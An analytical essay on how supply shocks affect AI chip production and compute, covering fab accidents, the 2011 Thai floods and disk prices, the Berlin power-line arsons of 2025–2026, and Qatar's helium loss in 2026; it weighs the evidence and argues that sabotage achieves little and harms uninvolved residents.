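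A 13-minute power cut at the same site on 15 June 2019 did far more damage. Toshiba's memory business shared the plant with the American company Western Digital. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about six exabytes of flash memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), roughly half its usual quarterly supply. Shilov's *Western Digital* (2019) reports that nearly all the equipment was working normally by the end of July. The accident cost Western Digital more than $300 million.

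Gwern also cites an estimate that this accident removed about 16% of the world's flash output for a quarter. Nobody measured that loss directly. Shilov (2019), in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, halved the site's share of world production, about a third, by assuming that the whole site had lost half its output, as Western Digital had. Toshiba did not publish its loss, which some observers put as high as nine exabytes.

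TSMC has recovered faster from its accidents. On 3 August 2018 a computer virus spread through its fabs in Taiwan after a mistake by its own staff. TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again two days later and the rest the next day (TSMC, 2018). It expected the stoppage to reduce the quarter's revenue by 3%, then soon lowered that estimate to 2%, according to a newspaper report by Chen. The company planned to deliver the delayed chips in the following quarter and did not change its revenue forecast for the year. Its annual report records a loss of NT$2.6 billion, or about $85 million.

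Two strong earthquakes have since interrupted the same fabs. After the first, on 3 April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70% of its machines within ten hours and all of its fabs within three days. It put the loss at about NT$3 billion. The second, on 21 January 2025, cost it an estimated NT$5.3 billion, but the company still expected its quarterly revenue to stay within its forecast range.

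Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, took longer to recover. It shut down on 16 February 2021, when a winter storm left the state short of electricity, and returned to normal production around the end of March. Samsung told investors that the shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million). The plant mostly made chips some generations behind the leading edge, and the loss came during a worldwide chip shortage.

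| Accident | Cause | Output lost | Time to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, December 2010 | Voltage drop of 0.07 seconds | At most 20% of two months' shipments, probably far less | 2½ days |
| TSMC, August 2018 | Computer virus | Chips worth about 2% of a quarter's revenue | 3 days |
| Toshiba and Western Digital, June 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About half of the site's output for a quarter (estimate) | About 6 weeks |
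| Samsung, February 2021 | Power shortage in a winter storm | About 71,000 wafers | About 6 weeks |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Earthquake | Chips and repairs worth about NT$3 billion | 3 days |

Losses of this size would barely delay AI. TSMC's loss in 2018 was less than two days of production. Even if AI chip makers lost a sixth of a quarter's output, as flash memory makers may have in 2019, the installed stock of AI chips would be about two weeks behind at the end of that quarter, assuming it normally grows 2.6-fold a year. The delay would shrink after that.

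None of these accidents destroyed a fab, and damage from a serious fire would take longer to repair. After a 2013 fire at an SK Hynix memory plant in China, Objective Analysis wrote in StorageNewsletter that the company might need two or three quarters to restore shipments if the damage was in a clean room.

### Why the same kind of accident had different effects on prices

The effect of these accidents on prices depended heavily on whether chips were already scarce. On 4 July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Niihama, Japan, killed one person and injured three. The factory made an epoxy resin for the plastic housings of chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) reported that it supplied more than half of the world's resin of this kind, and other reports of the time gave 50% to 60%. Objective Analysis later wrote that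 the explosion had removed more than 90% of the supply of "a certain epoxy". The higher figure may refer only to the type used in memory chips.

Within about a week, the price of a computer memory module rose from $33 to between $65 and $72, according to Tech Monitor. Yet Sumitomo had a month's stock of resin, other suppliers were running well below capacity, and chipmakers found alternatives within a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributed the price rise to the expectation of a shortage. Sumitomo's factory resumed production after more than four months.

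Memory then stayed scarce until the end of 1995, the longest shortage the market had known. Gwern noticed that the long-run decline in memory prices stalled from about 1993 to 1997 and suggested that the fire had lasting effects. But Jim Handy of Objective Analysis, whom Gwern quotes, wrote that a shortage was already developing in July 1993 and that other factors explain why it lasted. Handy's account is more convincing, because if chipmakers could replace the resin in a week, a lack of it cannot have held back memory production for two years. The fire probably set off a rush to buy in a market that was about to run short anyway.

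Three accidents in 2007 also show how much the effect of a disruption depends on the state of the market. After an earthquake in Japan in March, the price of flash memory jumped from $5.40 to $8.30 per gigabyte before settling at $6.25. Another Japanese earthquake in July had no effect on prices. In August a power cut at a Samsung plant raised prices by 10%, but within a month there was a glut, and over the next sixteen months the price fell to $0.80 per gigabyte.

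Toshiba's accident in 2010 likewise had no visible effect on flash memory prices or shipments the following year. In the yearly storage-industry totals that Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn compiled at IBM (*Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, 2017), the average price of flash memory fell by 34% in 2011 and the amount shipped grew by 78%. A few months before the accident, the research firm iSuppli had forecast growth of about 70%.

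Before the 2019 power cut, flash memory was so plentiful that its price was close to the cost of making it. I-Connect007's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* reports that Micron, a competitor, had decided to cut production by 10%. Part of the output lost in the power cut was memory that manufacturers had been struggling to sell. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to stay flat or fall slightly at the end of the year, but they rose. A later analysis carried by TechPowerUp listed the power cut and stronger demand than expected as causes.

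A shortage also affects some buyers much more than others. In 1993, the average memory price rose from $37 to $55 for large computer makers with long-term contracts, while small firms buying on the open market paid $89, up from $39 four weeks earlier. In 2010, Objective Analysis thought Apple was highly unlikely to run short, because it bought 25% to 30% of all flash memory and suppliers would cut deliveries to their smallest customers first. The large technology companies that buy most AI chips are in a similar position, so a modest loss of production would affect smaller AI companies and university laboratories sooner than the leading developers.

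Size alone does not protect a buyer, however. After a small fire in 2000 at a Philips fab in New Mexico, Nokia and Ericsson both heard that their phone chips would be about a week late. Nokia looked for other supplies as soon as it realised the delay would be much longer. Ericsson waited, and lost about half a billion dollars.

### The 2011 floods and the price of disk drives

In October 2011, slow-moving floodwater reached industrial estates north of Bangkok, where factories made disk drives and their parts. The floods killed hundreds of people across Thailand and displaced millions (Tom's Hardware, *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices*). They also stopped an estimated 25% to 40% of the world's disk-drive production capacity. The lower figure comes from CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012), and the higher from *Patting Myself On The Back*, a 2017 post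 by Rosenthal, who studies the cost of long-term data storage.

The actual fall in shipments is better established. The industry shipped 29% fewer drives in the last quarter of 2011, and the average price rose from $51 to $66, according to figures from iSuppli in Eddy (2012), *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*. Capacity was close to its pre-flood level by May 2012, and shipments recovered by September. Prices stayed high for another year.

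The online backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, reported that one of its usual drives cost $130, or 4.4 cents per gigabyte, in September 2011 and $249 two months later. According to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*, analysts had expected the market to recover in three months to a year, but the company's price did not return to 4.4 cents per gigabyte until September 2013.

Backblaze avoided more than half of the extra cost by switching to other brands, buying external drives and removing them from their cases, and asking friends, relatives and customers to buy drives on its behalf. Over two years it spent $2.31 million on drives. It would have spent $2.92 million if it had kept buying the same model, and $1.78 million if prices had continued to fall as before.

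Even when disk prices returned to their pre-flood level, the industry was still behind, because prices would have kept falling without the floods. Gwern took Kryder's law, the long decline in the cost of disk storage, to mean that prices halve every twelve months. In March 2011 he bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. He calculated that a drive twice that size should cost about the same a year later, but the cheapest he could find in March 2012 was $200. That is four times the expected price, or two missed halvings, so he estimated that the floods had set disk storage back by two years.

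Gwern reasoned that if research had continued during the shortage, manufacturers should have had improvements ready, and prices should then have fallen faster than usual. He saw no sign of this in 2012, so he forecast that prices would go back to halving every year from their new, higher level, without catching up to the earlier trend. All four forecasts were too optimistic.

| Date | Gigabytes per dollar, forecast | Gigabytes per dollar, actual |
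|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

The forecasts assumed a rate of progress that was too fast even for the years before the floods, so their misses are weak evidence that the floods slowed progress itself as well as interrupting it. Backblaze's cost fell from 11 cents per gigabyte in January 2009 to 4.4 cents in September 2011, or about 29% a year, which halves the cost every two years. If Gwern had started from the actual figure for March 2013 and assumed a halving every two years, he would have forecast 36.5 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014. He found 33. By that measure, prices were falling at nearly their old pace again but had not made up the lost time.

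### Mergers, weaker demand and a slowing technology

The IBM figures cover the whole industry over a longer period. The last column of the table multiplies price per gigabyte by density, the amount of data that fits on each square inch of disk. This gives a rough index of what buyers paid for a given area of disk, so improvements in density do not affect it.

| Year | Price per gigabyte (cents) | Drives shipped (millions) | Density (gigabits per square inch) | Price per area of disk (2010 = 100) |
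|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 27.2 | 540 | 380 | 163 |
| 2009 | 17.0 | 557 | 530 | 142 |
| 2010 | 10.0 | 652 | 635 | 100 |
| 2011 | 10.0 | 620 | 750 | 118 |
| 2012 | 10.0 | 577 | 750 | 118 |
| 2013 | 7.1 | 551 | 900 | 101 |
| 2014 | 6.1 | 564 | 900 | 86 |
| 2015 | 5.1 | 470 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 2016 | 3.9 | 425 | 1,100 | 68 |

The price per gigabyte fell by 39% a year from 2008 to 2010, stayed level for two years, and then fell by 21% a year until 2016. If it had kept falling by 39% a year, a gigabyte would have cost half a cent in 2016, about an eighth of the actual price. The two level years made the price 2.7 times what it would have been, and the slower decline afterwards raised it by another factor of 2.9. About half of the gap therefore opened after production had recovered. The floods can account for that half only if they also slowed later progress.

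Technical limits are a better explanation for the slowdown. Density grew by 39% in 2009 but by only 20% in 2010, the year before the floods, and by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2016. Rosenthal also dates the slowdown in disk prices to 2010. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a planning report for particle physicists, who store enormous amounts of data, attributed the slowdown to the physics of magnetic disks. It judged that the 30-year run of exponential growth in capacity per dollar was "almost certainly over", and expected no new technology to bring the next jump in capacity much before 2020.

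The index in the last column, which leaves density out, rose by 18% in 2011 and was back to its 2010 level by 2013. This matches Backblaze's experience that the price increase lasted about two years. The index is rough because its density figures may not match the average drive sold. A return to the 2010 level is also not a full recovery, because the price per area had been falling by about 22% a year before the floods. After 2013 it fell by about 12% a year.

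Mergers may explain part of that difference. Early in 2011, before the floods, Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's disk business and Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's. Seagate and Western Digital's combined market share rose from 62% in the third quarter of 2011 to 85% in the first quarter of 2012. An iSuppli analyst quoted by Eddy said this let them keep prices high. The average drive still sold for $63 in 2016, compared with $51 in 2010, although customers were also moving to larger drives for data centres.

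The brief loss of production from the floods raised prices for longer than the repairs took. Computer makers that feared another shortage signed long-term contracts for guaranteed deliveries, at prices about 20% above the pre-flood level. They might have found better terms if the mergers had not left so few suppliers.

It is less clear that the mergers slowed the technology. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) examines the disk-drive industry as it shrank from a dozen companies to three. It finds that additional competitors encourage innovation up to a point, after which the effect levels off. Growth in storage density had also begun to slow before the mergers.

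The jump in prices suggests that supply was short, since weaker demand normally lowers prices. In 2012 the industry shipped 7% fewer drives than in 2011 but took in 12% more revenue, which also fits a shortage. Western Digital attributed the fall in industry shipments to the floods. Using a statistical model of the market, Igami (2019) estimates that the floods raised the price per gigabyte by roughly 30% to 70% beyond what the cost of the disks inside the drives would explain.

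Demand mattered more in the years that followed. Shipments fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 425 million in 2016, as tablets replaced some personal computers and flash memory replaced some disks. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories for a shrinking market, and they gained less of the experience that normally makes production cheaper.

The evidence supports only part of Gwern's conclusion. The floods, with mergers and contracts contributing, set prices back by about two years, and the industry never made up that time. Progress was slower afterwards mostly because the technology was near its limits and the market was declining. Those conditions also made catching up unlikely, because engineers who are struggling to increase density do not accumulate improvements for manufacturers to release later. Gwern anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that every industry has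 peculiarities and that outsiders cannot know which ones will matter until a disruption happens. That is a good reason to be cautious about predicting a quick recovery, but one industry's failure to recover does not establish a general rule.

### Whether AI chips would recover in the same way

The biggest difference between AI chips and disk drives is the trend in demand. After disk makers repaired their factories, they sold fewer drives each year. Sales of AI chips are growing fast and depend less on technical progress, so chipmakers have a strong reason to rebuild lost capacity and to keep building new fabs while they do.

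If an accident cut AI chip output as much as the floods cut disk-drive output, it would fall by 29% in one quarter. Suppose it then stayed 20% down in the next quarter and 10% down in the third, before returning to its old path. By a rough calculation, a stock of chips that normally grows 2.6-fold a year would be at most about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. A year after the shortage ended, it would be about two weeks behind, provided that fab construction had continued.

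Strong demand would, however, make the effect on prices worse. Memory prices doubled in 1993 because buyers already expected a shortage, whereas in 2019 manufacturers had flash memory to spare. The market for AI chips and their memory is now closer to that of 1993, so an accident today would add to a shortage that AI has helped to cause. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of storage costs, mentions both the growth of AI and the Thai floods as shocks that have raised storage prices.

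Full order books would also make lost chips harder to replace. In 2018 TSMC could promise to deliver delayed chips a quarter later because it could fit the extra work into its schedule. A fab already running at full capacity could not make up the lost production.

AI chip production would probably recover more slowly than disk-drive production did, mainly because it is more concentrated. When the floods closed Western Digital's factories, Backblaze and other buyers could still turn to Seagate, whose main problem was a shortage of parts. TSMC has no comparable rival for AI chips. If it lost several leading-edge fabs at once, customers would wait years for replacements. No accident so far has caused a loss on that scale.

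## The Berlin power-line arsons and what small groups have achieved

Unlike an accident, arson can be deliberately repeated after the damage is fixed. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from Berlin, where arsonists cut power to large residential areas in September 2025 and again in January 2026. The people who claimed the January attack cited AI's electricity demand as one of their reasons. The two fires affected different parts of the city, and power returned within days both times. The outages seriously harmed residents, but the loss to AI must have been tiny.

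### The blackout of January 2026

On 3 January 2026, a fire destroyed high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin and cut power to about 45,000 households. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark, 2026) reports that the outage affected roughly 100,000 people, more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. It was the city's longest outage since 1945.

The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected its customers gradually. About 10,000 households had power again within a day, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism* reported that some 30,000 were still waiting on Monday, two days after the fire. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) put the number on Tuesday at 24,700. The operator had aimed to finish by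 Thursday but reconnected the last customers on Wednesday afternoon, according to RTÉ's *Power back on in Berlin after longest blackout since WWII* (2026). They had waited about 100 hours, and the repair was only temporary. These figures suggest that the average affected household went without power for two and a half to three days.

Temperatures were well below freezing, and many homes lost heating and hot water as well as light. Some buildings on the district heating network went cold because the heating pumps had no electricity, as Berliner Zeitung's *Kampf gegen den Kapitalismus* explains. Six hospitals had to rely on emergency generators. Lifts stopped in tall buildings, mobile phone networks failed in some districts, and police drove through the streets giving information by loudspeaker. An 83-year-old woman died, possibly as a result of the outage.

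The city declared a major emergency. It kept swimming pools open around the clock so that people could shower and warm up, used parked buses as heated shelters and offered to pay for hotel rooms. About 40 soldiers helped the relief organisations, some by refuelling generators. Frymark reports that the districts had too few generators for a long outage and that helpers struggled to move patients and house elderly people.

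### What the attackers said they wanted

A statement in the name of the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility, and the authorities judged it genuine. Far-left arsonists around Berlin have used this and similar names since 2011. The statement was mainly about fossil fuels, but it also blamed AI data centres for driving up electricity use, worsening climate change and expanding mass surveillance. It urged others to sabotage a long list of targets, including data centres, the chip industry, cars, weapons, air travel and golf courses. The writers did not share the worry behind most proposals to slow AI, that people might lose control of very capable systems.

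The group gave conflicting accounts of whom it had meant to hurt. RTÉ reported that the group said it had wanted to strike the fossil fuel industry, not cause power cuts. According to CBS News, the group said it had deliberately chosen wealthy neighbourhoods, and it apologised to poorer residents who also lost power. Five days after the fire, a second statement expressed regret about the effect on ordinary Berliners.

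A third statement came from people who said they had belonged to the original 2011 group. They had opposed military deployments and arms exports, and they rejected an attack that deprived the public of a basic service. According to Computer Weekly, nobody has been able to verify who wrote any of the three statements. If the third is genuine, people with different aims are now using the group's name, which fits Gwern's observation that terrorist groups tend to change their goals.

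### The September 2025 outage

The earlier fire, on 9 September 2025, came closer to an attack on the technology industry. It cut power to around 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses in south-east Berlin. According to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026), a letter with far-left content described the target as the Adlershof technology park and its companies and research institutes, which work on computing, robotics, biotechnology, space and weapons. Frymark lists this attack among those the authorities attribute to the Vulkangruppe, though the link is less clear than for the January fire.

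Berliner Zeitung's *Stromausfall* reports that restoring power everywhere took about 60 hours. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million. Most customers who lost power were households with no connection to the technology park.

### A slow investigation

Federal prosecutors took over the January case within three days. They opened an investigation into membership of a terrorist organisation, sabotage, arson and disruption of public services. Some German media suspected that a foreign state had instigated the attack, but the security services considered this unlikely.

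The police have had more visible success with the September case. On 24 March 2026, about 500 officers searched 17 properties in Berlin and three other states, according to Infostart's *Hajtóvadászat indult Németországban* (2026). They were investigating two men and two women aged 28 to 36, but lacked strong enough evidence to detain them. The four went to court to stop the police from examining phones and other devices seized in the raids. A year after the fire, the court had not ruled. If it decides in their favour, prosecutors may be unable to use the devices as evidence.

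In July 2026, Mandurino, citing the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, reported that federal police had also identified suspects in the January attack. No details about them had become public. The investigation is difficult partly because the Vulkangruppe consists of small cells that act independently, so finding one does not necessarily lead the police to another.

People using the same name have carried out occasional attacks in Berlin for about fifteen years, although Gwern had expected states to suppress groups of this kind. His view of the skill needed to interrupt a power supply also looks weaker. The police believe that as few as four people may have carried out the September attack, though Frymark thought the January one showed a high level of professionalism.

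### How German law and politics responded

The German parliament was already considering a law to protect critical infrastructure when the January attack happened. The bill would require operators to assess their risks and prepare plans for sabotage and natural disasters. It would also standardise the reporting of major disruptions and require each federal state to set up a central body to apply the rules. Frymark expected the blackout to lead to a stricter version. Berlin's senator for energy, Franziska Giffey, wanted the authorities to publish less information about the grid.

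The Federal Network Agency, which regulates both telecommunications and electricity, revised its advice to mobile phone companies after the two outages. It proposed keeping a core set of transmitters working in an emergency, with longer-lasting batteries, more generators and backup satellite links. IT-Administrator's *Strategiepapier* notes that the advice places no new duties on the companies. The agency wants data-centre operators to take part in future work on it.

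After a first successful attack, German owners and officials responded more slowly than Gwern expected chipmakers to. An arson near Berlin stopped Tesla's factory in March 2024, but the districts still lacked generators in January 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Gwern was writing about companies protecting their own investments, whereas a public grid serves many customers who each lose a little and cannot decide alone to protect it.

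The attack damaged Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, politically. He had played tennis that day and made false claims about his role in the relief effort, and he later gave up his place as his party's lead candidate in the September election. The attackers probably did not want to help the far-right party AfD, but Frymark judged that the blackout had done so. The AfD was the only party to organise coordinated help for residents.

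### How far this was from a sustained disruption

A sustained loss of power would require someone to cause each new outage before the operator had repaired the last one. The September outage lasted about two and a half days, and the January attack came 116 days after the September one:

2.5 days ÷ 116 days ≈ 2%.

The first fire cut power in the south-east of Berlin and the second in the south-west, so neither district had a second long outage. Even if both fires had hit the same district, it would have had power for about 98% of the time between them.

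If every outage lasted as long as the one in January, it would take about 88 a year to keep a single district without power all year. Berliner Zeitung reports that the federal government knows of 13 arson attacks on power equipment in Berlin and Brandenburg since 2011, which is fewer than one a year. The group would have to attack roughly a hundred times as often, in one district, while the police were looking for it there.

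A group could cause a longer loss without repeated attacks only by destroying something that takes years to replace. The Berlin fires did not do this, so Stromnetz Berlin could restore supply with a provisional repair and finish the permanent work later.

### How much AI could have lost

The January blackout was large for a city, but losing that much power would barely affect AI computing worldwide. The 45,000 households would need about 45 megawatts if they used as much electricity as American homes. Suppose that the businesses brought the total to 100 megawatts and, unrealistically, that all of it had been powering AI chips. AI computing worldwide used roughly 30 gigawatts by mid-2026, so losing 100 megawatts for 100 hours would eliminate about 20 minutes' worth of the world's AI computing.

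The true loss must have been much smaller, because most of the electricity went to homes. Some companies and researchers in either district may still have lost several days of work, especially at the technology park. But the fires did not affect the supply of new AI chips or the great majority of those already installed.

The 2024 attack near the Tesla factory, which stopped car production for a week, is a better guide to what a small group could do to one large site. If a one-gigawatt AI data centre stood idle for a week, the loss would equal five to six hours of the world's AI computing. The developer using the site would be affected more. Its training run might finish about a week late, and customers might notice slower service.

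A group that disliked AI for its energy use might count even a short interruption as a success, since it saves some electricity and attracts attention. Someone who wanted more time to make AI safe would gain almost nothing from it.

### A longer record of small attacks

People sabotaged computers for political reasons long before the current AI boom. In the early 1980s, a clandestine group of French computer workers called CLODO attacked technological infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly, which mentions the group in connection with research by Thomas Dekeyser. CLODO disappeared after a few years, and French offices continued to buy computers.

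The Vulkangruppe name has been in use for much longer. The group's early targets were railways. In 2018 an arson claimed under the name cut power to about 6,500 homes and 400 businesses in another part of Berlin, and in 2020 the group claimed a fire at a research institute for digital infrastructure. Tesla was a target in 2021, while its factory was still under construction, and again in 2024.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism at the University of Bath, described the 2025 attacks on Tesla as part of an anti-technology campaign with roots in insurrectionary anarchism. People in this tradition reject formal organisation and act in small groups that choose their own targets. This helps explain how a name can stay in use for fifteen years, since the police cannot end the campaign by arresting a leader, and a new group can adopt the name without having met its earlier users. The lack of formal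 organisation also makes sustained disruption harder, because no one can plan a series of attacks on one target or decide who replaces those who are caught or give up.

A second explanation for their persistence is psychological. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, Amarins Jansma and colleagues connect extreme climate activism with a search for personal significance. If they are right, a person can find an attack worthwhile even when it changes nothing, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of whether they work.

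Several further attacks in 2026 had smaller effects. In early September, someone tried to disrupt power lines near coal-fired power stations in three German states. Police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). They found explosives in his possession and letters that justified the attacks as a fight against fossil fuels. At least two of the attempts worked, and individual power-station units shut down, but ZDFheute's *Sabotage des Stromnetzes* reports no harm to the public. Brandenburg's interior minister, Jan Redmann, said the lights had stayed on and the trains had kept running, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *Fehlgeleiteter Einzeltäter*. He still promised new security laws, including powers for private infrastructure operators to defend themselves against drones.

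On 5 October, a fire in the Marzahn district of Berlin cut power to 19 businesses. A previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath"), claimed responsibility. taz's *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* reports that the group was targeting three companies whose products have both military and civilian uses. One of them makes machines for producing and repairing semiconductor parts, so this attack was more closely connected to the chip industry than the January one. Nothing suggests that AI was the motive.

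The Berlin government described the attack in *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*, its answer to a parliamentary question from two AfD members, Kohler and Vallendar (2026). The outage lasted 106 minutes, until the grid operator connected a mobile generator. The government had received no reports of injuries and had no information linking the group to the Vulkangruppe. The attackers wrote that they had considered the harm done in January before deciding to go ahead. Far fewer people lost power than in January, so the outage was easier to end.

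| Attack | Who lost power or production | Duration | Who claimed it, or whom police suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Berlin, March 2024 | Tesla's factory, and nearby homes and businesses | Factory stopped for a week | Vulkangruppe |
| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses | About 60 hours | Anonymous far-left letter; four suspects |
| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | Vulkangruppe |
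| Three German states, September 2026 | Individual power-station units | No public outage | One man, arrested within about a week |
| Marzahn, Berlin, October 2026 | 19 businesses | 106 minutes | Kinder des Zorns |

Austria may have had a similar case. About 20,000 households in Linz briefly lost power in November 2026, and police believe someone deliberately damaged a substation. dpa-AFX's *Österreichs Staatsschutz ermittelt nach Stromausfall* (2026) reports that police had no indication of who was responsible, so the motive may not have been ideological.

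German authorities recorded 1,184 far-left offences connected with climate or the environment in 2023, 617 in 2024 and 165 in 2025. The government warned that these totals depend heavily on individual events and campaigns. They also count minor offences alongside serious ones, and the worst blackouts came after the total had fallen sharply. Another large outage could still happen even if fewer people were willing to break the law, since a handful of people can cause one.

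### Why people worried about AI reject such attacks

The best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI want governments to stop or slow its development, and they oppose violence by individuals. Yudkowsky argues against sabotage in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, partly because he thinks terrorism achieves less than nonviolence.

The Berlin attacks support his point, although they are only a few cases. They imposed large costs and drew attention to the attackers' views, but AI's demand for electricity continued to grow. The public debate was mostly about protecting the grid, the mayor's conduct and the police investigation. Even people who claimed to have founded the Vulkangruppe condemned the January attack. A campaigner who wants voters to support limits on AI would have reason to fear the same reaction.

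Several companies in at least two countries are developing the most capable AI systems, so even a better-planned attack that stopped one company's data centre would give the others an advantage, and customers and investors could move to them. A law or treaty can apply to all these companies at once and stay in force for years. Yudkowsky's support for military enforcement by states follows the same reasoning, because states could announce the rules in advance and apply them to every developer.

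The attacks in Germany caused hours or days of local disruption, not a meaningful delay to AI development. Sabotage could be defended on the grounds that laws may come too late and that even a short delay is valuable if the danger is great enough, but these attacks give that argument little support. The argument also relies on the attacker's own judgement of the danger, which there is good reason to distrust because of the unilateralist's curse. The harm, however, is certain, and it falls on people who have no influence over AI, as it did on the residents of 74 care homes in Berlin.

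## The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026

A country at war can interrupt a supply for much longer than a small group can. On 2 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Ras Laffan, a gas-processing complex in Qatar that produced about 30% of the world's helium, and production there stopped. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and eight months later most of Qatar's usual exports were still missing. Fabs need helium, and those in South Korea and Taiwan had bought most of theirs from Qatar. In March, analysts warned that chipmakers might run short within weeks. Yet chip production apparently continued, and sales of AI chips kept rising.

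### What helium does in a fab

Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Fabs use it to cool wafers and lithography machines without contaminating them, and to carry reactive chemicals into the chambers where machines lay thin films on the silicon. Technicians also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its small atoms pass through gaps that would block other gases. In CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, the president of the American chipmaker Polar estimates that 40% to 50% of the machines in his factory use helium.

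Other non-reactive gases exist, but they would cost far more, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A South Korean professor cited in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* saw no workable alternative to helium for cooling wafers. A fab can also capture its helium and clean it for reuse, but this helps in a shortage only if the fab has already installed the equipment. Several Chinese firms are developing systems that recover up to 98% of the helium.

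The main way to replace a lost source is therefore to buy helium from another country. This takes time, because chipmakers need very pure gas and approve each source before relying on it. Asian chipmakers had traditionally approved only Qatari and American helium. Chipmakers also cannot build up large reserves, because liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers. For the same reason, suppliers normally have to deliver it within 45 days. One consultant estimated that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply.

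South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to trade figures in Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which include helium, at nearly 88%. Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* gives lower figures for helium from all the Gulf states combined, 55% for South Korean manufacturers in 2025 and 69% for Taiwan in 2024.

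### Two attacks and a blockade

QatarEnergy, the state-owned company that runs Ras Laffan, halted production on the day of the drone attack. The Qatari defence ministry reported no casualties, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). QatarEnergy then issued force majeure notices, which release a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. Some buyers had received notices by 3 March, according to Argus Media's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to some LNG buyers* (2026), and MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers* dates the public statement to 4 March. The later of the two Tom's Hardware articles dates both the attack and the declaration two days too early.

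Missile strikes on 18 and 19 March did more lasting damage, though again they injured nobody. They disabled two of the complex's gas-liquefaction units, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years. The damage also reduced helium output, because helium is a by-product of processing natural gas. According to the company's statement in KeyFacts Energy's *QatarEnergy Update Following the Missile Attacks on Ras Laffan Industrial City* (2026), the loss was 14% of Qatar's helium exports. That is 8.8 million cubic metres a year, or less than 5% of world production.

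The blockade accounts for most of the remaining loss, and it could end long before the repairs are finished. Mills and Rashad report in *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* that QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said in September that normal gas operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening. The condition of the helium equipment is less certain. CBS News asked about it for *Helium is way more important than you might think* but got no answer from Ras Laffan.

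Iran could thus prolong the shortage without hitting Ras Laffan again, as long as ship owners believed the strait was unsafe. In early October, an unidentified object struck a Greek-owned gas tanker near the strait.

### Why the warnings of March came too early

On 4 March Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said an outage of more than about two weeks could force distributors to move their equipment and renew their approvals, which might take months. At the end of March, Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) reported another consultant's warning that companies might slow or even stop making chips. A manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the chip industry, said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others.

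Six weeks of stock lasts longer than six weeks if some deliveries continue. A Korean company that lost the 65% of its helium that came from Qatar would have used up its stock in about nine weeks, and a Taiwanese company that lost 88% in about seven. Fortune (2026) also reported on 21 March that the shortage had not yet begun, because containers filled before the war normally took several weeks to arrive. By this rough calculation, fabs had until May or June to find other helium. TSMC may have had longer, since the director of a Taiwanese research institute estimated the company's stock at "several months".

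Predictions that Qatar would soon recover were wrong too. In late June its prime minister expected gas production to return to normal within a few weeks, according to Egypt Independent's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026). Three months later, al-Kaabi said the company was still producing very little.

### Who went short

The world had a small surplus of helium when the war began. The table compares the loss with chipmakers' use. The table's figures for total supply and demand come from Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, and its figure for Qatar's production comes from the US Geological Survey. Estimates of chipmakers' share of demand range from 10–15% (Krugel 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*) to one-fifth (CBS News).

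| Helium | Million cubic metres a year |
|---|---|
| World supply before the war | 184 |
| World demand | 170 |
| Qatar's production | 63 |
| World supply without Qatar | 121 |
| Chipmakers' demand | 17 to 34 |

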